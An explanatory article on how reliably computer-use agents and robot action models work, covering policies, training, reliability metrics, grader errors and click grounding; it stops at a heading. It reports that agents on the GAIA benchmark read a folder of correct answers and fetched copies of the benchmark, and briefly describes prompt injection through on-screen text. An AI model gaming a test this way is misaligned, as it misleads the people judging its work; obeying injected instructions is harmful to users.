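# How reliably foundation models act on screens and in the physical world

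## How a model turns observations into actions

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, mostly text and images from the internet, and then adapted to many uses. In a chatbot, the output is text that a person reads. An action-taking model is a foundation model whose output goes to software or a machine that executes it. The two main families are computer-use agents and vision-language-action models (VLAs). A computer-use agent operates software by clicking, typing, scrolling and sometimes running code. A VLA maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot movements.

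The harm an error does depends on where the model's output goes. A wrong sentence in a chat has no further effect until somebody acts on it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an equally small error in live software can delete a file, expose a password, send money to the wrong place or permanently misconfigure a system. In a kitchen, it can make a robot break a cup. Models that act on screens and models that act in the physical world nonetheless run the same cycle, which *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj and colleagues, 2026) divides into perceiving, reasoning, remembering, planning and acting.

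### The policy

The rule by which a model chooses its next action is its policy. For computer-use agents Chen and colleagues write it as

π(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c)

π stands for the policy and the vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that the model takes action a at step t, given everything to the right of the bar. The goal g is what the user wants done. The constraints c are rules the model must follow while doing it, such as a spending limit or a folder it must not touch. The observation oₜ is what the model receives at this step, such as a screenshot. The history hₜ is whatever the model carries over from earlier steps, often a running record of previous screenshots and actions. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in one attempt at a task.

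Robotics uses nearly the same notation. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2024) conditions the action on a language instruction and on the earlier states and actions. The formula has no separate symbol for constraints, so a constraint such as "don't spill" has to be included in the instruction or built into the system around the model.

The formula contains an observation rather than the state of the world because the model sees only part of that state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment for computer-use agents, treats computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a true state, each action moves it to a new state, and the model receives only a partial view of the result. A screenshot, for example, shows the windows on top but not the files underneath. Chen and colleagues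 add that relevant state may arrive late or already be out of date, because windows can change without the model acting and a permission prompt can appear after the model has formed its plan. Similarly, a camera cannot show how heavy a cup is or what is behind the robot's own hand.

Two different states can produce the same observation. For example, a form may look the same on the screen whether the server has saved it or lost it. To act differently in the two cases, the policy must use the history or take a further action that brings new information, such as reloading the page.

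### Submitting an expense form

GitHub (2026) demonstrates its Copilot assistant operating desktop applications by having it work through an expense report in the Safari browser. The mechanics are easiest to follow in Anthropic's developer manual *Computer use tool*, which documents how the company's model, Claude, controls a desktop.

Suppose the user asks the agent to claim a taxi fare of 42 dollars under "travel" and to submit nothing else. The model receives this request and a screenshot of the browser with the empty form. It returns a short batch of structured commands: a left click at the pixel coordinates (512, 371), the text "42.00" to type, and a request for a new screenshot. The model has no direct connection to the computer, so a separate program reads the commands, moves the mouse, presses the keys, and sends back the results. For the click and the typing, "OK" is enough. The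 screenshot comes back as an image, which the model uses in the next step.

Small errors in that exchange can send a click or typed text to the wrong place. The model's coordinates refer to the screenshot, so a program that halves the screenshot's width and height before sending it must double the coordinates before clicking. Typed text goes to whatever the last click selected, so Anthropic instructs developers to run a batch of actions in order and stop at the first failure. But if a click lands on a neighbouring field, the program still returns "OK" because the mouse button was pressed, and the amount is typed into the date field. The mistake is visible only in the next screenshot.

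The agent handles the category menu and the receipt upload in the same way. Anthropic's manual warns that dropdown menus can be awkward to operate by mouse and suggests keyboard shortcuts. After the agent clicks "Submit", the page may take a few seconds to respond, and the agent can use a wait command. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no command, or when the loop reaches its limit on the number of rounds. Nothing in this loop independently checks that the claim went through. According to the manual, Claude sometimes continues without checking that its actions succeeded, and developers can counter this by telling it to take and assess a screenshot after every step.

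A model's action space is the set of commands it can use. Anthropic's has 17 commands, including dragging, scrolling, holding a key and zooming in on small print. In the environment that Xie and colleagues built, the model writes its mouse and keyboard actions as lines of Python code, so it can put a click inside a loop. It also has three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, the last of which marks a task as infeasible. As input, the model can also receive the accessibility tree, a structured text list of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers.

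### Putting a cup in a sink

*OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an openly published model of the same name that controls a robot arm. If the instruction is "put the cup in the sink", the model receives that sentence at each step, along with a single 224-by-224-pixel colour image from a camera that views the arm from outside. It outputs seven numbers. Six specify how far to move the robot's hand along each of three axes and how far to turn it about each of them. The seventh sets the gripper.

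Language models produce tokens, the units of text in their vocabulary, rather than measurements, so the designers divided the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. The range runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data, so that a few extreme movements don't widen the bins. If the range along one axis were ten centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.4 millimetres. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) notes that many newer VLAs instead attach a separate component that generates continuous movements.

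The arm carries out the displacement, the camera takes another image, and the model computes the next seven numbers. OpenVLA does this about six times a second on a high-end consumer graphics card. If moving a cup to the sink takes fifteen seconds, the model makes about ninety decisions, compared with perhaps a dozen rounds for the expense form. The model receives no message confirming a grasp, so it must judge from the next image whether the fingers hold the cup or have closed beside it.

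*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which builds its experiments on OpenVLA, gives the model's history length as one, so the model sees only the current image and hₜ in the formula is empty. If the hand hides the cup for a moment, the model can't use earlier frames to work out where the cup was.

RT-2, an earlier VLA from Google DeepMind, has an eighth output, a command to end the attempt, which the model should issue when it has succeeded. While controlling a robot, RT-2 can output only valid action tokens (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023, *RT-2*), so the robot can execute every output. RT-2 therefore cannot ask the user a question, and it also has no equivalent of the FAIL action available on screens.

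### Learning from demonstrations and from results

Developers train such policies in two ways. The first is imitation learning, in which the model learns from recorded trajectories of somebody doing the task properly. At each step, training makes the demonstrated action more probable, given what the model would have observed at that moment. It does this by minimising the sum of −log π(a*ₜ | hₜ, oₜ, g, c) over all steps, where a*ₜ is the demonstrated action. For OpenVLA, this is the ordinary next-token training of a language model, except that the loss counts only the action tokens. The data were 970,000 robot demonstrations, and training passed through them 27 times, whereas language models usually see their data once or twice. For RT-2, 13 robots collected data in an office kitchen over 17 months, and Brohan and colleagues mixed these data with images and text from the web.

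Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own scored attempts, without recordings of the right action. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more probable, with the aim of maximising the expected total reward over a trajectory. The main difficulty becomes scoring the task rather than demonstrating it. In the environment of Xie and colleagues, a script inspects the computer at the end and awards 1 for success, a fraction for partial success and otherwise 0. The model also earns 1 if it correctly reports FAIL on an impossible task. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different checking functions to cover 369 tasks. Ma and colleagues note that roboticists fall back on imitation where a reward is hard to define.

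Reinforcement learning is easier on a virtual computer than on a physical robot, because a developer can run many copies of the computer and reset each one after a failed attempt, while someone has to reset real objects by hand. This probably explains part of why computer-use agents and robot models have been trained differently. OpenAI trained its first computer-use agent with reinforcement learning on top of a model that could already interpret images (*Computer-Using Agent*, 2025). RT-2 and OpenVLA learned their movements by imitation. However, Ma and colleagues cite a VLA, π*0.6, that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning.

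### Where software and physical action differ

Developers can rehearse software actions harmlessly in a test environment that saves the complete state of a virtual machine and restores it at any time. For robots, such rehearsal needs a simulator, which only approximates the real room. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of physical action as irreversible. It cites a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because the software misread the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Some software actions are irreversible too, since restoring a snapshot can't recall a payment or a leaked password, and many physical errors are easy to repair. When a humanoid robot dropped a panel during a trial shift at Xiaomi's car plant, a second robot on wheels picked it up, according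 to The Insider's *Человекоподобные роботы Xiaomi впервые отработали восьмичасовую смену на автозаводе компании*.

An expense form does not change much while the model computes, and Anthropic's wait command allows pauses of up to 300 seconds. But Chen and colleagues describe failures in which the screen changes between the moment the agent checks it and the moment the agent clicks. A robot faces this problem more often because its surroundings often change while the model computes. The largest version of RT-2 produced one to three actions a second, and a smaller one about five. At three actions a second, a hand moving at 30 centimetres a second travels ten centimetres between decisions, and a cup that has started to tip keeps tipping.

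A computer-use agent's screenshot mixes the user's own material with text from strangers, because anyone who can send an email or publish a web page can put words on that screen. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows instructions in such content even when they conflict with the user's, a problem called prompt injection. Doing the same to a robot through its camera is harder, because a person normally has to place something in front of it, but this does not guarantee safety. RT-2 could put an object on a particular number or icon without any robot training on those cues, so written signs do affect what a model like this does.

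A click can do whatever the logged-in account is allowed to do. Chen and colleagues distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises, since the same mouse movement can open a menu or confirm a deletion. Vendors therefore put limits around the model. InfoQ (2025) reported that Operator, OpenAI's first agent of this type, handed control to the user for passwords and refused banking transactions. GitHub has Copilot ask before it takes control of an application. Approval by application is coarse, because approving the browser once may cover every site where the user is logged in.

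A robot's reach, speed and strength determine what it can do, since everyday objects such as cups have no passwords to restrict access. Yang and colleagues cite a lawsuit by a former safety engineer at the robot maker Figure, who alleged that its humanoids could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. Makers can set physical limits. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the company 1X gives its home robot NEO a soft, 30-kilogram body, lets owners mark rooms as out of bounds and initially blocks all cooking.

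### From RT-2 to the systems of late 2026

The term "vision-language-action model" dates from July 2023, when Brohan and colleagues presented RT-2. OpenVLA followed in June 2024. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) credits it with removing a major barrier to reproducing such work, because anyone could download the model. Commercial computer use began on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic announced a public beta in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024). The software developer Simon Willison thought the important novelty was the model's ability to return exact coordinates on a screenshot, which earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not do. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025.

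By late 2026, computer use had become a standard feature of commercial assistants. GitHub released it in public preview for Copilot on 1 October 2026. Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* announces a version that works in a background window while the user does something else. The News International's *Google adds AI-powered computer use to Gemini app on macOS* reports that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already offer similar features.

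Robots are at an earlier stage, and their designs vary more. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-layer design for humanoids: a general vision-language model interprets the scene and the request, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns that interpretation into movement commands, and a fast controller coordinates the body. Huh and colleagues left out the VLA and had Astra, OpenAI's latest large language model, call ready-made skills such as walking to a place or opening a drawer. Their robot tidied a kitchen it had not been in before.

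Most deployments are still trials. Xiaomi's robots sorted car panels for just over eight hours with two breaks to recharge, and the company says they met the workstation's daily quota. NEO does basic chores alone, while a remote human operator handles the rest in sessions that become training data. Figure has published its own results from 30 unfamiliar homes, where its robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the obstacle to ordinary use is that a robot that can do a task once is much easier to build than one that can do it hundreds of times a day for years.

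## How reliability is defined and measured

Developers usually report an action-taking model's success rate, the share of attempts in which it completed the task. Figure, for example, reported a 56% success rate for its robots in unfamiliar homes. That rate is an average over homes and chores, so the owner of one home can't tell from it whether the robot will fold the towels properly every day or fail every other day. A success rate also doesn't reflect how serious the failures were, since a badly folded towel and a broken window each count as one failure.

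Engineers usually define reliability more strictly, as whether a system dependably performs its intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*). Anyone who claims reliability must therefore say what counts as a failure, under what conditions the claim holds and what evidence supports it. That evidence may no longer apply if the model, the prompt or a tool changes.

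Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that anyone can apply this definition directly to AI agents yet. An agent on the open web gets requests that nobody listed in advance, and it can reach the right result in an unsafe way. As a working substitute, they propose twelve measurements grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

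### Two agents that both average 90%

On a set of ten office tasks, one agent might solve nine every time and never solve the tenth, while another solves each task 90% of the time and fails at random. Both have an average success rate of 90%. A company could give the tenth task to a person and leave the rest to the first agent. It would have to check all of the second agent's work, because any run of any task may fail.

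Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference as outcome consistency. They run each task several times and compute

C = (1/T) Σᵢ (2p̂ᵢ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂ᵢ is the share of runs in which the agent solved task i. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The first agent therefore scores 1. The second scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, given enough runs. With only five runs per task its expected score would be about 0.71, because many tasks with a real risk of failure would happen to come out five for five.

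An earlier version of the consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so a task completed in four of five attempts scored no better than one completed half the time. Four readers noticed the mistake, so consistency figures from the first preprint are out of date. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online results page, explains the correction.

Two related measures describe what happens over k attempts at the same task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

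pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and researchers average these values over the whole set. With eight attempts at each task, the two agents compare as follows.

| Agent | Average success | Outcome consistency | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves nine tasks always, one never | 90% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Solves every task 90% of the time | 90% | 0.64 | over 99.9% | 43% |

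The erratic agent is better when judged by pass@8. That is the right measure when someone can easily discard failed attempts, as when a programmer tests eight versions of a function and keeps one that works. But when an agent works in a live email account, a failed attempt may already have sent the wrong message. For repeated unattended work, pass^k is closer to what the user experiences.

### The four dimensions

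Consistency covers an agent's actions and use of resources as well as its outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues compare which types of action an agent used in different runs, the order in which it used them, and how much time, money and computation each run took. An agent that takes different steps every time is harder to audit, even when it gets the right result.

Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when something irrelevant to the task changes. The score is the accuracy after the change divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. The change is a fault in the agent's tools (such as a timeout), a new format (such as renamed data fields), or a paraphrase of the user's request.

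Predictability concerns the agent's own confidence, and whether a user can rely on it when deciding what to check. One component is calibration. Researchers sort the attempts into bins by stated confidence and, in each bin b, compare the average confidence c̄ with the actual success rate ȳ. The calibration error is

Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of attempts in the bin and N the total. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 60 tasks and solves 75% of them, then states 50% on another 40 tasks and solves half. Its error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The calibration score is one minus the error, here 0.91.

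Good calibration alone may be of little use. The erratic agent above could report 90% confidence every time and have no calibration error, yet its reports would never help anyone tell its failures from its successes. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates the two. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The overall predictability score uses the Brier score, which penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Rabanser and colleagues again subtract it from one.

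They use "safety" narrowly, for the rules an agent breaks during ordinary work and the harm that could follow, and leave deliberate attacks aside. Risk is

P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

that is, the probability that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. The safety score is one minus the risk. A language model reads the record of each run, looks for violations and grades them. Low severity counts 0.25, medium 0.5 and high 1.

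The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and good results elsewhere would hide them. They would instead impose a hard constraint that safety must not worsen. But their safety score can also hide rare disasters, because it is based on the probability of a violation multiplied by its severity. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic 1% of the time scores 0.99, so a buyer should look at probability and severity separately.

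### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several steps. In the τ-bench tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline, talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. In both benchmarks the agent works by calling software tools, without a mouse or a robot arm, so the results apply to agents that click on screens and to VLAs only by analogy.

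Each model attempted every task five times, with random sampling turned off where the settings allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks with faults injected into 20% of tool calls, with changed field names and date formats, and with five paraphrases of each request that imitated hurried typing. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795 for OpenAI's December 2025 model. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829 for the April 2026 model. Even that small gain in consistency is uncertain, because with 26 tasks the score rises by 0.037 if a single task goes from three successes in five attempts to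 five.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so consistency scores need careful reading. The top agent in Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* has an accuracy of 34.7%, while the sixth has 74.7%.

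Most models handled injected faults and changed formats well, but several became less accurate when a request was reworded. The test's design may partly explain this difference. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the program around the agent automatically retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would therefore meet an unrecovered fault in only about 2% of its calls.

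Calibration improved, rising from 0.728 for GPT-5.2 to 0.890 for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, and Anthropic's recent models did particularly well. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. These models have become better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but not at identifying which tasks they will fail.

Recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common remaining violation was a wrong charge or refund. The improvement was not uniform, since GPT-5.5 violated a constraint in 6.4% of cases, slightly more than GPT-5.2 (5.1%). Its violations had an average severity of 0.6, so its risk was 0.064 × 0.6, or about 0.04.

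The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used to measure reliability. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.69 for overall reliability, while the most accurate solves 80.0% and scores 0.85. The weaker agent already scores 0.92 for robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. The two agents differ widely in predictability, at 0.43 and 0.81, but much less in consistency, at 0.72 and 0.77. The evidence of a lag is therefore much stronger for consistency than for overall reliability.

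### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. They concede that a model which always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report full confidence. But current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with equal accuracy can also fail in very different ways. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that developers can identify and repair, while the other fails on different tasks in every run.

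The formula for outcome consistency shows how large such differences can be. If average accuracy is a, consistency cannot fall below (2a − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same chance of success. At 80% accuracy, consistency can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99%, it must lie between 0.96 and 1, so measuring it separately adds little.

The objection becomes stronger as accuracy rises, at least for consistency on the tasks the benchmark covers. It is weaker for robustness, because an agent can do very well on a benchmark's wording and fail when a user phrases the request differently. It is also weak for safety, since a model with 99% accuracy may still delete a database in the other 1% of cases. How much unreliability matters also depends on whether someone checks the work. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can help someone who reviews everything it does, but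 Rabanser and colleagues consider it unacceptable for unattended work.

### When the grader is wrong

All these scores depend on judging correctly whether each attempt succeeded. For computer-use agents, a script usually does this by checking a web address, a piece of text or, as in OSWorld, the final state of the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks, including OSWorld, had recorded as failures. Two language models from different companies judged every attempt from the full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

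Of the failure verdicts, 15.3% were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of cases, the agent had done the task but the scoring script marked it as a failure. This happened on the WebArena benchmark, for example, when an agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. In another task, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out.

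Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 attempts on WorkArena, whose scripts check records in business software, but they found wrong verdicts in 17.5% of attempts on OSWorld and 21.7% on both WebArena and AssistantBench. These rates are rough because each benchmark had only 23 to 57 attempts. The overall rate also depends on who judges the verdicts. All reviewers checked the same 104 attempts, which deliberately included the hardest cases, and the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one language model to 20.2% for one group of people.

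The average error would change a typical score by a few points. If an agent scores 60% on 100 tasks, about four of its 40 failures would really be successes and about two would be impossible tasks, so its corrected score would be roughly 65%. As agents improve, these errors make up a larger share of their failures. On a benchmark where 3% of tasks are impossible, those tasks account for most failures by an agent that scores 96%.

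Scripts can also pass an agent that should have failed. Dong and colleagues did not look at recorded successes, but Princeton's tracker documents one way this happened on GAIA. The agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the benchmark. The Princeton team removed the answers from the folder and blocked common sites that hosted such copies. It also found that a missing software component had made the agents fail every task with an Excel file.

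Correctly judging that an agent failed doesn't explain why it failed. Dong and colleagues attributed only 13.9% of the 122 genuine failures to execution errors, such as clicking the wrong element. The largest category, at 29.5%, was agents repeating an action without noticing that it had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept displaying "No Results".

### What a few robot trials can prove

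Robot studies often include few trials because people have to reset the objects by hand. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, notes that papers in that field typically report 10 to 20 real-world trials per condition, without confidence intervals.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. A common way to calculate what this says about its true success rate is the interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which robot studies such as *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) still cite:

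[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the robot may fail about half the time or only once in seventeen attempts. A second robot that succeeds in 6 of 10 trials has an interval from 31% to 83%, so ten trials each cannot establish which robot is better. Even with 10 successes in 10 trials, the lower limit is 72%. With 40 successes in 50 trials, the interval narrows to between 67% and 89%.

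The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. If an experimenter tests the old model in the morning and the new one in the afternoon, the change in light can favour one of them. An experimenter who knows which model is running may place the cup a little more conveniently for the new one.

The Toyota Research Institute's LBM team designed the tests in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) around these problems. A large behavior model is a policy that learns many manipulation tasks from robot demonstrations, here about 1,700 hours of them. To test whether this broad training helps, the team adapted the model to individual tasks and compared it with policies trained from scratch on one task. It ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and usually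 ran 200 per combination in simulation.

The experimenters ran every policy once from each starting arrangement of the objects, in random order and without knowing which policy was running. Before each run they restored the arrangement by matching the camera view to a reference image. They recorded whether the robot succeeded and which steps it completed. Other people rechecked about 27% of the nearly 2,700 runs and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of them. The team used a stricter threshold for statistical significance when it compared several policies, because more comparisons produce more differences by chance.

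Over all tasks combined, the broadly trained models did better after adaptation, both in simulation and on real robots. On individual tasks, 50 trials were often too few to establish a difference. Among five long tasks that were new to the model, such as slicing an apple, success counts showed a difference between the two approaches on only two, while the share of completed steps showed one on four. For laying a breakfast table, the adapted model needed only 15% of the task's demonstrations to outperform a policy trained on all of them.

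The team also found problems that a success rate alone would not have shown. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the adapted model succeeded in only 33.5% of runs, and in 89 of 200 runs the robot never moved from its starting position. In another task, turning a mug the right way up, robots did better in reality than in simulation, probably because the simulator's time limit cut off runs that an experimenter would have allowed to finish. After the evaluation, the team found that it had scaled the training data incorrectly, which may have lowered the results of the model without adaptation.

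Newer statistical methods can reduce the number of trials needed. The survey of robot hands describes tests that check the results after every trial and stop once the difference is clear. One needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier procedures. Another, which also gives credit for partial progress, reduces the work by up to 70% compared with a fixed number of trials. In RoboArena, a shared evaluation project, seven institutions have together run more than 600 real trials that compare two policies at a time without revealing which is which.

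These methods mainly help establish which of two policies is better. The Toyota team designed its tasks to be hard enough for success rates around 50%, where differences are easiest to see, so its absolute rates are little guide to how dependable such a robot would be at work. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time takes about 300 trials in a row without a failure.

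## Finding the right target on a screen

A computer-use agent that has decided to fill in the amount on an expense form still has to find the amount field on the screen. To test this kind of grounding, researchers give a model a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the amount field", and the model returns a position. They usually count the answer as correct if the position falls inside a rectangle around the right element.

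*ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on five datasets and found that 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hit another element rather than empty background. Random clicks would have hit an element only 23% to 39% of the time. Different models often chose the same wrong element. Clicking the wrong element can do more harm than clicking the background, because an agent that should open "Review details" on an invoice may press "Pay now" instead.

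### What the model receives

One option is to give the model the screen as text, using a web page's code or the accessibility tree. The text lists each element's type, label and position, so the model can select the "Submit" button without interpreting an image. But the list may contain errors. In *GroundGUI*, Xie, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected training data from such lists and found that some positions were unreliable. They ran a visual detector, OmniParser V2, over those screens and discarded a listed box if its overlap with the detected box was less than half of the area the two covered together. A list can also omit whatever a program draws as a picture, such as the contents of a design canvas, and it usually has no entry for the gap between two letters where a cursor should go.

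Developers can instead run a detector over the screenshot and draw a numbered box around each element it finds, a technique called Set-of-Mark. The model then answers with a box's number, such as 17, instead of coordinates. However, it cannot choose an element that the detector missed, and the numbers may cover small labels. In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared OmniParser, paired with GPT-4o, with their own model JEDI-7B, which writes coordinates. On web pages, OmniParser with GPT-4o found 88.0% of text targets and 59.6% of icons, while JEDI found 94.4% and 84.2%. JEDI had also trained on millions of grounding examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks. But the gap was wider on icons, which would make sense if detectors tend to miss elements without text.

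A plain screenshot contains everything a person would see, but the model has to work out what each shape does. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a "white rectangle problem", in which a model that scores 85% on a standard benchmark can confuse a spreadsheet's formula bar with the browser's search bar because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen.

### How the model gives its answer

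When elements on the screen are marked with numbered boxes, the model outputs a number and the surrounding program clicks inside that box. Most grounding models instead write coordinates as text, according to *SafeGround* (2026). They produce "512, 371" the same way they would produce a word.

Ordinary language-model training is not ideal for predicting click coordinates, because it counts a wrong hundreds digit and a wrong units digit each as one wrong token, even though the first moves the click by at least 100 units and the second by at most nine. In one stage of training, Xie, Tian and colleagues therefore weight hundreds digits three times as heavily as units digits, and tens digits twice as heavily. In this stage, the model learns to match the digit probabilities of a frozen copy of itself that receives the screenshot with the correct element highlighted.

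The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each instruction, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it lands in the box and 0 otherwise. Training compares each reward with the average of the other seven. If two attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86, and each failure gets 0 − 2/7, or about −0.29, so the successful answers become more probable. If all eight miss, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why the stage with the highlighted screenshot comes first. But most of the improvement came from the training data rather than these two stages. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of professional software, the original model scored 49.9%. Training on the new examples raised this to 62.4%, and the two later stages added 1.5 points.

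A model that writes coordinates must also use the same scale as the surrounding program. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) asked the general-purpose models it tested to answer in the pixels of a 1024 by 768 image. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly answered on a scale from 0 to 1000 instead and scored 3.1%. Converting the same answers to pixels raised its score to 78.1%. In live software, an agent with this fault would click in the wrong place nearly every time, although a developer could fix the fault with one line of code.

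A model can also select a region of the image by attention. It divides the screenshot into small patches and computes an attention score for each, which reflects how relevant the patch is to the instruction. GUI-Actor, which introduced this approach to grounding, combines the scores into a single location without writing out coordinates. In the comparison by Xie, Tian and colleagues, it found 92.1% of targets on the standard benchmark ScreenSpot-v2, while GTA1-7B, a model of similar size that writes coordinates, found 92.4%.

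ConClick combines the two methods. The model still writes coordinates, but during training Zhang and colleagues also use its attention to score whole elements:

S(box) = log[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)]

Here sᵢ is the combined attention score of patch i, and N is the number of patches in the box. The exponential gives most weight to the highest-scoring patches. One part of the training loss then compares the target with a distractor, a wrong element that an existing model had actually clicked:

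log(1 + exp(m + S(distractor) − S(target)))

The margin m sets how far ahead of the distractor the target should score. With a margin of 1, the loss is about 2.1 if the target is one point behind the distractor and about 0.1 if it is three points ahead. Training on only 4,292 such pairs and an equal number of ordinary examples raised one model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 54.7% to 66.0%.

### Small targets and a second look

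An icon 16 pixels wide and high takes up about 0.003% of a 3840 by 2160 screen. Many models shrink large screenshots before processing them. Xie, Deng and colleagues limited images to roughly 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels) when they trained JEDI. Shrinking the screenshot to 1080p would leave the icon eight pixels wide.

The coordinates a model outputs can also be too coarse. If a model divided each axis of a 3,840-pixel-wide screen into 256 bins, as OpenVLA does for robot movements, neighbouring positions would be 15 pixels apart horizontally and about 8 vertically. A 16-pixel icon would usually contain just one horizontal position, so choosing the neighbouring one would miss the icon. A column border three pixels wide would contain a position only one time in five. On a scale from 0 to 1000, positions would be 3.84 pixels apart horizontally, so about four would fall within the icon.

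Zooming in helps with both problems. A crop of 1920 by 1080 pixels fits within JEDI's limit at full resolution, so the icon keeps its 16 pixels and covers four times as large a share of the image. Zhang and colleagues use this in ReClick, a procedure that runs after training:

1. The model predicts a click on the full screenshot.
2. Attention scores select two of four overlapping regions that might contain competing elements. The program crops these and the area around the first click, and enlarges each crop to twice its size.
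3. The model predicts a click in each crop, which gives four candidates in total.
4. The program chooses the candidate that is most probable in the other views and closest to the other candidates.

ReClick raised the score on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests large professional screens, from 66.0% to 72.4%. The average gain over three benchmarks was only 3.0 points, so the method helped most on those screens. It needs up to four passes over images instead of one, which makes each click slower.

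### What the benchmarks contain

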